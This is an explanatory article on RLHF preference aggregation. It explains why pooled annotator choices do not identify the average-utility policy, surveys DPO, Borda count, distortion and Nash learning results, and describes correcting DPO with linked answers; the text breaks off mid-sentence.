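# Using information about individual annotators to identify the target policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback

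## Preference training and the question of identifiability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. For a language model, these people, called annotators, mostly read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers gather many of these choices, often pool them without recording who made each one, and adjust the model until it tends to write the kind of response that annotators pick. This procedure assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale of quality. When annotators want different things, no such scale exists, and developers have to decide what to train for. A natural aim is the policy (the rule by which the model produces responses) with the highest average utility across all annotators. Developers cannot in general identify this policy from pooled choices, however many they gather, but they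 sometimes can with extra information about individual annotators.

RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of post-training, the set of procedures that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. RLHF comes after instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. A more recent addition to post-training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference training mostly deals with qualities that no program can check, such as style and tone, which people reasonably disagree about.

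### From choices to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models and that many later systems followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a pairwise choice from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

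To learn from such choices, developers need an assumption about how people make them. Suppose an annotator attaches a number $u(x,y)$, a utility, to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. (Papers in this field often call it a reward.) The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the annotator chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

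The log-odds of the choice equal the difference in utility. When the utilities are equal, the annotator chooses each response with probability 50 percent. A difference of 1 raises the probability of choosing the response with higher utility to 73 percent, and a difference of 5 raises it to more than 99 percent. One way to derive the formula, adopted in *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), is to assume that random noise from a Gumbel distribution is added to each utility at the moment of choice, and that the annotator picks the response with the higher total. Many papers divide the utility difference by a temperature before applying $\sigma$, so that a high temperature brings the probabilities closer to 50 percent. The formulas here take the temperature to be 1.

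In the standard pipeline developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score $r(x,y)$, by maximum likelihood. For every recorded choice of a winner $y_w$ over a loser $y_l$ the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, and training lowers the total. They then adjust the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability with which the language model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, to maximize

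$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

with the fitted score standing in for $u$. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, and it grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy could wander off to odd texts on which the reward model never had any data and scores badly.

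This objective has an exact solution. Write out the penalty, collect terms, and the objective turns into $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{u(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Take two responses that are equally likely under the starting model and differ in utility by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the better response ends up with 73 percent of the probability they share; with $\beta = 0.2$ it gets over 99 percent. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out the danger in this: when the penalty is weak, a small error in the learned utilities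 becomes a large error in behavior.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since it sums over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that nobody has to. Solving the formula above for utility gives $u(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and when one subtracts the utilities of two responses to the same prompt, the awkward term cancels:

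$$u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula makes the probability of each choice depend on the policy alone. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to fit the policy to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It matched or outperformed the older pipeline on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. But DPO and reward modeling fit the same assumption to the same choices, so what the choices leave undetermined is the same for both.

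### Identifiable, consistent, and merely short of data

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely. Suppose developers had unlimited data on people's choices, and so knew exactly how often people pick each response over every other. The quantity is identifiable if only one value fits those frequencies. If two values fit equally well, collecting more choices of the same kind can't show which is correct.

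An estimation method, such as a training loss, is consistent if its result approaches the true target as the amount of data grows. An inconsistent loss converges on a wrong answer instead, and a better loss may fix this. When the target is not identifiable, no loss can be consistent for it, and estimating it requires a different kind of data or a further assumption. Collecting more of the same data solves neither problem, though it does help when an estimate is imprecise only because it rests on a few hundred choices.

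Training does not require the utility function to be fully identifiable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) makes this precise by treating a data source as a function $f$ of the true utilities, and the intended use, such as computing a best policy, as another function $g$. Several utility functions may fit the same data, but the ambiguity is harmless if $f(u)=f(u')$ always implies $g(u)=g(u')$, meaning that every utility function that fits the data leads to the same policy.

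A single Bradley–Terry annotator passes this test. The curve $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, so a choice frequency of 73 percent can come only from a utility difference of 1, and unlimited choices therefore determine every difference exactly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the short explanation for a theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which covers the more general case of an agent acting over many steps. A constant for each prompt remains unknown, because adding 10 to the utility of every response to that prompt does not change the choices. It does not change the policy either, since the extra factor $\exp(10/\beta)$ appears in every term of the solution and in $Z(x)$, and so cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state these two facts as lemmas, and Ouyang and colleagues shift their scores so that answers written by their contractors average zero.

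The result depends on the annotator making mistakes. An annotator who always picked the better response would reveal only the order of the responses, not the size of the gaps between their utilities. Such an annotator would make the same choices among three responses with utilities 0, 1 and 10 as among three with utilities 0, 9 and 10. Yet with $\beta=1$ and a starting model that gives each response equal probability, the best policy gives the middle response about 0.01 percent of the probability in the first case and about 27 percent in the second. The gaps have to be inferred from how often the annotator picks the worse response. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the precise form of the noise, which real people are unlikely to follow exactly. Even with one annotator, then, the target policy is identifiable only if the Bradley–Terry model is right. If it is, the difficulty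 begins only when there are several annotators.

### Annotators who want different things

Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time. Very different situations could produce that rate. If all the contractors shared one utility function and each picked the better response 84 percent of the time, two of them would agree on about 73 percent of pairs, and all disagreement would be noise. The agreement rate would be the same if there were no noise but 84 percent of the contractors preferred one response and 16 percent preferred the other. Standard practice is to assume the first situation, treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth, as Halpern and colleagues put it in their survey.

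Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, drop that view and work with annotator types. A type is a group of annotators who share one utility function, such as people who like long answers or people with a particular political outlook. They use groups because estimating a separate function for each person would take far more data than any one person supplies. Let type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the population and have utilities $u_k(x,y)$. Each type follows the Bradley–Terry model, so a randomly drawn annotator chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(u_k(x,y_1)-u_k(x,y_2))$.

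One could train a policy for each type. That requires knowing the type of whoever is using the model, and there are subjects, such as factual truth or safety, where a developer may want one standard for everybody. Shirali and colleagues therefore look for a single policy, and they replace utility in the penalized objective with average utility. The solution keeps its form, and it is the target policy:

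$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\,u_k(x,y)\Big).$$

In one of their examples, nine people in ten slightly prefer a certain response, which has utility 1 for them against 0.5 for the alternative. The tenth finds it offensive and gives it $-10$ against 0.5. Average utility is $-0.1$ for the offensive response and 0.5 for the alternative, so with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that gives both equal probability, the target policy gives the alternative about 65 percent. If everybody voted for the response they liked better, the offensive one would win nine to one. Because the target policy depends on the exponential of average utility, it is proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the policies that the types would choose for themselves, so a response's probability falls quickly if one type's own policy would almost never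 produce it.

### The case for the average

Shirali and colleagues give a technical argument for using the average utility rather than, say, the utility of the worst-off type. With a single annotator, the unknown constant in the utility is harmless. With several types, each type has its own unknown constant, and the choices don't show how these constants relate to each other. A rule $f$ that combines the types' utilities for a response into one score must give the same result whatever the constants are; otherwise the data do not define a target.

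An example with two responses shows how a rule can fail. Halpern and colleagues compare a uniform response, worth 2 to everyone, with a divisive one, worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. A max-min rule, which ranks responses by the utility of the worst-off type, prefers the uniform response, 2 against 1. So does Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, 4 against 3. Adding 5 to both utilities of the half that got 1 from the divisive response changes no choice probability. But the uniform response is now worth 2 and 7 to the two halves, and the divisive one 3 and 6, so both rules prefer the divisive response, with a minimum of 3 against 2 and a product of 18 against 14. The two responses have equal average utility both before and after the change.

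Proposition 3.1 of Shirali and colleagues gives the general result that the rule $f$ must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' utilities plus a constant. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ list the utilities of two responses type by type. The solution of the penalized objective depends on differences in score, so adding the same list of constants to both $r_1$ and $r_2$ must not change $f(r_2)-f(r_1)$. Adding $-r_1$ shows that this difference depends only on $r_2-r_1$. Apart from a constant, $f$ is therefore additive, and an additive function that is also continuous or monotone is linear. The paper states the condition in terms of rankings, which is slightly too weak because the exponential of a weighted sum ranks responses just as the sum does. Under the penalized objective, however, such transformations change the policy, so the conclusion holds.

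This leaves the weights open, since a rule that counts one type and ignores the rest is also affine. Shirali and colleagues choose weights equal to population shares because any others would count some people for more than others, although equal counting also assumes that a unit of utility means the same for different people. Aouad and colleagues reach the same target using a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under that theorem, a group that judges risky prospects coherently and respects unanimous preferences must rank those prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

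The proposition also covers only rules that score a response from its own utilities. When a rule compares a response with something else, the unknown constants cancel. Borda count, roughly the share of comparisons a response wins, therefore escapes the proposition, as Shirali and colleagues note. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses another criterion that escapes it, minimizing the largest regret of any type, where regret is the shortfall from what would be best for that type. Aouad and colleagues assume an outside option that has utility zero for everyone. A common zero of that kind would make even max-min well defined, although the result would then depend on which option serves as zero. A developer who cares most about the worst-off therefore still has options, but cannot simply read off each type's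 utilities and maximize the smallest.

Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question and allow that a policymaker might give extra weight to disadvantaged people. In some cases, they doubt that a utility function exists at all. They warn against treating the trained policy as a statement of what the population wants.

When the target is the average, pooled pairwise choices do not in general identify it. Researchers have looked for the missing information in two or more answers from the same annotator, choices among three responses, labels from every annotator type on the same pair, utility functions fitted to each annotator, annotators' own statements of how much better one response is, and the time they take to choose.

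## Why pooled pairwise choices do not reveal average utility

Suppose two populations of annotators compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with temperature 1. In Population 1, 60 percent of annotators prefer A by 1 unit of utility and 40 percent prefer B by 1 unit. In Population 2, 74 percent prefer A by 1 unit and 26 percent prefer B by 3.886 units.

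| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Choices that go to A | Average utility of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 60%, by 1 | 40%, by 1 | 54.6% | +0.20 |
| Population 2 | 74%, by 1 | 26%, by 3.886 | 54.6% | −0.27 |

An annotator who prefers A by 1 picks it with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$, and one who prefers B by 1 picks A with probability 0.269. Population 1 therefore picks A with probability $0.6\times0.731+0.4\times0.269=0.546$. An annotator who prefers B by 3.886 picks A with probability 0.020, so Population 2 also picks A with probability $0.74\times0.731+0.26\times0.020=0.546$. (The two results differ by about one in a million because 3.886 is rounded.) A's average utility advantage over B is $0.6-0.4=0.20$ in Population 1 and $0.74-0.26\times3.886=-0.27$ in Population 2, so A is the better response for Population 1 and B for Population 2.

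With pooled data, a developer sees A win 54.6 percent of the time in both populations. A reward model fitted to these choices scores A above B by 0.185, because $\sigma(0.185)=0.546$. This is close to the true difference in average utility for Population 1 but has the wrong sign for Population 2. With $\beta=0.2$ and a starting model that gives both responses equal probability, training on this score produces a policy that chooses A 72 percent of the time, whereas the target policy for Population 2 chooses A 21 percent of the time.

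*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical case that resembles Population 2. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The few low-income customers depend on that information. Training on the pooled choices teaches the assistant to omit it, even though including it would give higher average utility.

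### The general impossibility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved an early version of the general result, for annotators who never err. These annotators' choices show how many people prefer A to B but not how strongly, so the average difference in utility between A and B can change sign without changing any choice. Even with unlimited choices of this kind, every algorithm that converts them into utilities misranks the average utilities of at least one population.

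A single Bradley–Terry annotator's errors reveal the size of the utility gap between two responses, but *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that pooled errors from two types of annotator do not reveal the average gap. In one of its example populations, everybody prefers B by $\log 2$, about 0.69, and so picks A one time in three. In the other, half the annotators prefer B by $\log\kappa$ and the other half by $\log\frac{\kappa+4}{2\kappa-1}$. The pooled share for A is one third whatever the value of $\kappa$. At $\kappa=1000$, half the annotators prefer B by 6.9, the other half prefer A by 0.69, and B's average advantage is 3.1. That advantage grows without limit as $\kappa$ does, so any algorithm that sees only the pooled choices can be wrong about it by an arbitrarily large amount. B is the better response in both populations, so the proof concerns only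 the size of its advantage. That size still changes the target policy. With $\beta=1$ and a starting model that gives A and B equal probability, the target policy gives B 67 percent in the first population and 96 percent in the second at $\kappa=1000$.

Proposition 5.1 of Shirali and colleagues shows that no algorithm can learn even the ranking of responses by average utility from anonymous choices. This holds for any continuous choice curve, including Bradley–Terry, and for any set of two or more responses, even if the algorithm only has to beat random guessing by a fixed margin.

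One proof multiplies everyone's utilities by a large number $\gamma$, then adds indifferent annotators until the original ones make up a share $1/\gamma$ of the total. This leaves average utility unchanged but brings the pooled choices close to an even split. Suppose that everybody originally preferred A by 1. With $\gamma=100$, 1 percent of annotators prefer A by 100, the rest are indifferent, and A wins 50.5 percent of the time. If everybody had originally preferred B by 1 instead, A would win 49.5 percent of the time. A larger $\gamma$ brings the two figures closer together, so no fixed number of choices is enough to reliably tell which option has the higher average utility in every population with the same average utilities.

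That argument alone leaves open whether unlimited choices could settle each case, since enough choices would distinguish 50.5 from 49.5. Another of their proofs shows that even unlimited choices can be insufficient. It constructs a population of at least four types in which every comparison splits exactly evenly, although one response has the highest average utility. Any of the responses could be that one, so an algorithm can only guess which it is.

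Pooled choices can be more informative under extra assumptions. Earlier results on mixtures of ranking models show that choices can determine the utilities of two types of annotator if there are sufficiently many responses. Procaccia and colleagues note that their theorem does not contradict these results, but a developer would have to know that there are only two types. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary training ranks responses correctly if annotators' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. The condition fails if one response divides people more than the others do, as the one about the Pell Grant does. Assuming that utilities vary smoothly across the population can also weaken the impossibility result.

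### The choice curve flattens

The target policy depends on the average of the utility differences, but pooled choices give the average of $\sigma$ applied to those differences. Because $\sigma$ is not linear, the second average does not determine the first. Pooled data would be enough if $\sigma$ were linear, as they are for questions whose answer probability is linear in utility.

But $\sigma$ is approximately linear only near zero. Strengthening an annotator's preference from 0 to 1 raises the probability of choosing the preferred response by 23 percentage points, but strengthening it from 3.886 to 10 raises that probability by only 2. If the minority in Population 2 preferred B by 10, A's average disadvantage would grow from 0.27 to 1.86, but its share of the choices would fall only from 54.6 to 54.1 percent. An annotator with a moderately strong preference already picks the same response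 almost every time, so a much stronger preference barely changes the choices.

The error therefore depends on how much the utility differences vary between annotators. The observed share is 0.546 in both populations. In Population 1, where everyone's preference has the same strength, the probability at the average difference is $\sigma(0.20)=0.550$, close to the observed share. In Population 2, it is $\sigma(-0.27)=0.433$.

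### What standard training finds instead

Maximum likelihood returns scores even when no single utility function fits the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank responses by Borda count, a quantity named after a voting rule:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the dataset draws the competing responses, and $P$ is the probability that a random annotator prefers $y$. The result holds because, at the minimum of the training loss, the win rate that the fitted scores predict for each response must equal its win rate in the data. The predicted win rate rises with the response's score, so a response that wins more often gets a higher score. Shirali and colleagues proved the same for DPO, where the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ takes the place of the score. With a single annotator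 type, Borda count ranks responses by utility, so this causes no problem.

With several types, it can favor a response that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types judge summaries of different lengths:

| Annotator type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
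| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. Two types in three prefer it to the short summary by 1, and in the pooled choices they outweigh the third type, which prefers the short summary by 3. The same is true against the long summary. The medium summary wins only 50.3 percent of comparisons with either alternative. With $\beta=1$ and a starting model that gives all three summaries equal probability, DPO would give the medium summary a probability of 33.6 percent, slightly more than the others, whereas the target policy gives it 26.4 percent. The main error in this example is that DPO doesn't favor the short and long summaries, which have higher average utility.

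Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that when annotators never err, Borda count averages percentiles instead of utilities. Each response's percentile is its rank among that annotator's utilities for all responses. Two responses can therefore both score near the top for the same person, even if that person loves one and only likes the other. They add that giving less weight to extreme utilities hurts the low-income students but may also be good, because a policy that serves whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

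Borda count also differs from majority rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that it can fail to rank first a response that beats every other one head to head. Siththaranjan and colleagues found populations in which the majority favors the response with higher average utility in every pair, yet standard training still gets the ranking wrong.

They also looked for such effects in real training data. HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, combines choices by annotators told to pick the more helpful response with choices by those told to pick the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each set and on both together, then scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4 percent of cases, the model trained on harmlessness in 3.7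 percent, and the model trained on both in 25.1 percent. The disagreement here came from the instructions rather than people's values, but pooling the data hid it in the same way.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a spread of utilities for each response instead of one score. Scoring each response by the low end of its spread cut the rate to 13.4 percent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. Developers can use the method to detect some disagreement in pooled data and act cautiously on it. But the method cannot recover average utility in general, as the researchers' impossibility theorem implies.

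### The ranking depends on which responses annotators compare

Unlike the target policy, Borda count depends on how developers assemble the dataset, because $\mathcal{D}$ appears in its definition. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types and three responses, K, L and M. The responses have utilities 6, 1 and 4 for the first type and 3, 9 and 4 for the second, so L has the highest average. Even with unlimited data, DPO prefers L to K if M makes up 2 percent of the responses in the dataset and K and L share the rest equally, but it prefers K to L if M makes up 4 percent.

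Duplicates have a similar effect. Procaccia and colleagues consider three responses and three types, with utilities rounded here to one decimal:

| Share of annotators | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Average utility | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

F has the highest average utility and the highest Borda count. But G beats H in 64 percent of comparisons, while F loses to H in 55 percent. Adding an exact copy of H therefore helps G and hurts F, and G then has the highest Borda count. Exact copies are easy to remove, but language models often produce responses that differ only by a synonym. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. This makes the scores robust to near-copies, but their impossibility theorem still applies because it covers every algorithm that uses pooled choices.

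Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to test how often the ranking could change in this way with real opinions. They treated people's political leanings (Republican, Democratic, or neither) as types. For each type, they estimated the utility of every answer option from the share of people who picked it, assuming that this share is proportional to the exponential of the option's utility. They then computed Borda counts and looked for the smallest change from a uniform sampling distribution that would alter the ranking.

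Among 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, such a change in the sampling distribution could alter the ranking in 306, or 20 percent, and the top option in 136. In half of those 306, it was enough to move less than 23 percent of the sampling probability from some options to others (a total variation distance below 0.23). One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Under uniform sampling, Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it second or third. Average utility put "not at all likely" first. A change of 0.2 in the sampling distribution changed Borda count's top option.

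The researchers chose that question as an illustration. For most questions, Borda count and average utility gave the same ranking, probably because the groups often answered alike. The utilities also rest on the strong assumption that people of the same type share a utility function, so if two Republicans answer differently, the model treats the difference as noise. Dividing people into finer types might reveal more disagreement. The surveys also did not ask people to compare chatbot responses, so the results show that the problem can arise with ordinary opinions, but not how often it arises in preference training.

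### How much average utility is at stake

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that on some population the method achieves only half of the best possible average utility. The ratio is meaningful only if utility has a zero point, so they assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1. They use "temperature", written $T$ here, for the factor that multiplies the utility difference before $\sigma$ is applied, so annotators rarely err when $T$ is high.

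If each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{T}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-T}}{1-e^{-T}}$$

when there are many responses. At $T=5$ this is about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues suggest $T\approx4.6$ as plausible, since an annotator would then pick the worst possible response over the best possible one 1 percent of the time, and the bound is about 2.34. For large $T$ it grows like $T/2$, and as $T$ approaches zero it approaches 1. More reliable annotators thus make the worst case worse, because their choices lie on the flat parts of the curve and say less about the strength of their preferences.

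The proof builds a population in which a small minority gives one special response utility 1 and all others 0. The majority gives the special response 0 and all others a small utility. At $T=5$, if that small utility is 0.01, a minority of about 2.5 percent is enough to make the pooled annotators choose each response in any pair half the time. The special response then has an average utility of about 0.025, and each of the others slightly under 0.01. Since the data look the same whichever response is special, a method that has to choose among many responses will almost always miss the special one.

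When each annotator makes two or more comparisons, the proof no longer covers every method. It still covers methods that give a response at most a $1/m$ chance, where $m$ is the number of responses, if that response loses head to head to every other. RLHF without a penalty follows this rule, which seems sensible but causes the harm in the example. If the special response is made slightly less popular, it loses to every alternative, so the rule limits it to a $1/m$ chance even though its average utility is still the highest. Gölz and colleagues note that a more elaborate method might identify this response from the pattern in each annotator's answers.

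RLHF does worse than the bound. With no limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model, its distortion at $T=5$ is above 2.5 and at most the square of the bound, about 6.4. With a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially in $T$. Suppose the starting model almost never gives response C, so the limit forces the policy to choose between A and B. At $T=5$, let 97 percent of annotators give A, B and C utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, and let 3 percent give them 0, 1 and 0. The average utility is 0.194 for A and 0.03 for B. Both usually lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because the 3 percent strongly prefer it to C. If C appears 150 times as often in the dataset as A or B, the comparisons with C determine the scores. RLHF then scores B above A and loses a factor of more than 6 in average utility, although A beats B in 71 percent of their direct comparisons.

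That construction needs a dataset whose responses are very different from those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the responses match. They also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if developers can choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer who has only pooled choices can still look for the method with the best worst case. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that turns out to have the best worst case, although its aim was to avoid forcing preferences into a single score per response. Such scores cannot reproduce a cycle like the one in the example with duplicates, where F beats G, G beats H and H beats F.

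Their method trains a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers one to the other. It then looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{Nash}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy and the player whose response people prefer wins. As in RLHF, developers usually add a KL penalty, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this gives the game a unique equilibrium. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy chooses F, G and H with probabilities of about 42, 15 and 42 percent. Adding a copy of H would only split H's 42 percent between the two copies, whereas it would make RLHF switch from F to G. Munos and colleagues also note that a preference model depends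 much less than a reward model on which responses the dataset contains, because it does not reduce a response's record against all the others to one number.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has exactly the distortion of their lower bound, for any starting model, any limit on the KL divergence and any way of choosing pairs. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, the choice curve lies below a straight-line bound:

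$$\sigma\big(T(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;T\,(L\,u-\ell\,v),\qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(T)-\frac12}{T}.$$

Let $u$ be the utility of a response from the Nash policy and $v$ the utility of a response from the policy with the highest average utility. Because the right-hand side of the inequality is linear, averaging over annotators and responses replaces $u$ and $v$ there with the two policies' average utilities. The averaged left-hand side is at least zero because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against the best policy. Hence $L$ times the average utility of the Nash policy is at least $\ell$ times the best average utility. The best average utility is therefore at most $L/\ell$ times that of the Nash policy, and this factor equals the lower bound.

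*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers the population as a whole but not its subgroups, which may do much worse. The paper asks whether a system that sees users' settings and saved information could provide the guarantee for many groups at once.

Nash learning also fails to find the target policy. Without a KL penalty, it always gives response A in Population 2, because A wins 54.6 percent of the time. It does the same in Population 1. If each annotator's less preferred response has utility zero, the average utility in Population 2 is 0.74 for A and 1.01 for B. B's average is 1.37 times A's, which is within the factor of 2.02 that the bound allows for utilities in that range.

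## Linking several answers to the same annotator

A developer can learn something new from pooled data by recording which answers came from the same person. A random identifier attached to each answer is enough, so the annotator's name and type can stay unknown.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) explains the principle with coins. Suppose we flip each of many coins twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times and the rest show one of each, almost all the coins must be close to fair. A mixture of coins biased toward heads and toward tails could give the same overall share of heads, but more of those coins would land the same way twice.

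Annotators who choose between two responses behave like such coins. In Population 1 of the running example, an annotator who answers twice picks A both times with probability $0.6\times0.731^2+0.4\times0.269^2=0.350$. In Population 2 the probability is $0.74\times0.731^2+0.26\times0.020^2=0.396$. The pooled share of choices for A is 54.6 percent in both, so only the linked answers can distinguish the populations. Having 1,000 annotators answer twice is enough to detect the difference, because the standard error of the observed rate of double-A answers is then about 1.5 percentage points, a third of the 4.6-point gap. The calculation assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent once that annotator's utilities are fixed, which is a strong assumption for real people.

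### Correcting DPO for disagreement

Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to estimate how much utility differences vary between annotators, and then adjust DPO accordingly. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a randomly drawn annotator prefers A to B, negative if the annotator prefers B, and let $\bar\Delta$ be its average over the population. A Taylor expansion relates an annotator's choice probability to that average:

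$$\sigma(\Delta)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\sigma'(\bar\Delta)\,(\Delta-\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,(\Delta-\bar\Delta)^2.$$

Averaging over annotators removes the middle term, because deviations from an average cancel, and turns the squared deviation into a variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. The paper calls its method first-order corrected DPO because the variance term is the first nonzero term that DPO leaves out, although it comes from a second-order expansion.

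Since $\sigma''=\sigma(1-\sigma)(1-2\sigma)$, the new term has the opposite sign to $\bar\Delta$. To this order of approximation, disagreement therefore pulls the pooled share toward 50 percent. The correction compensates by fitting a larger utility difference to the same share.

### Why anonymous data do not reveal the variance

The correction requires $\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$, but Proposition 5.2 of the paper shows that no M-estimator can consistently estimate it from anonymous choices. An M-estimator picks the value that minimizes a sum of losses, one for each data point. Maximum likelihood and most training methods in machine learning work this way.

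The proof takes an arbitrary loss $\rho$ for a candidate variance function $V$. Each data point contributes $\rho(y_1,y_2;V)$ if the annotator chose $y_2$ and $\rho(y_2,y_1;V)$ if the annotator chose $y_1$. With unlimited data, the total approaches its expected value. Neither $V$ nor $\rho$ depends on who the annotator was, so averaging over annotators affects only the choice probability. The expected loss therefore depends on the population only through $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)]$, the pooled share. Two populations with the same pooled shares lead to the same estimate, whatever loss the developer picked.

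The running example shows this for every kind of estimator. The variance of $\Delta$ is 0.96 in Population 1 and 4.59 in Population 2, yet anonymous choices from the two have the same distribution. Without links, a developer can't compute the first correction to DPO, let alone the target policy.

### Estimating the variance from linked pairs

Shirali and colleagues assume a dataset in which each entry holds two choices by one person, usually about different prompts. Let $o$ be 1 if the person chose the second response in the first comparison and 0 otherwise, and let $o'$ be the same for the other comparison. They train a network $J$, the joint-likelihood model, to predict the product $o\cdot o'$ from the two prompts and the four responses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, makes the network's output approach the probability that the product is 1. For a person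 with fixed utilities and independent errors, this probability is the product of two choice probabilities, so $J$ approaches

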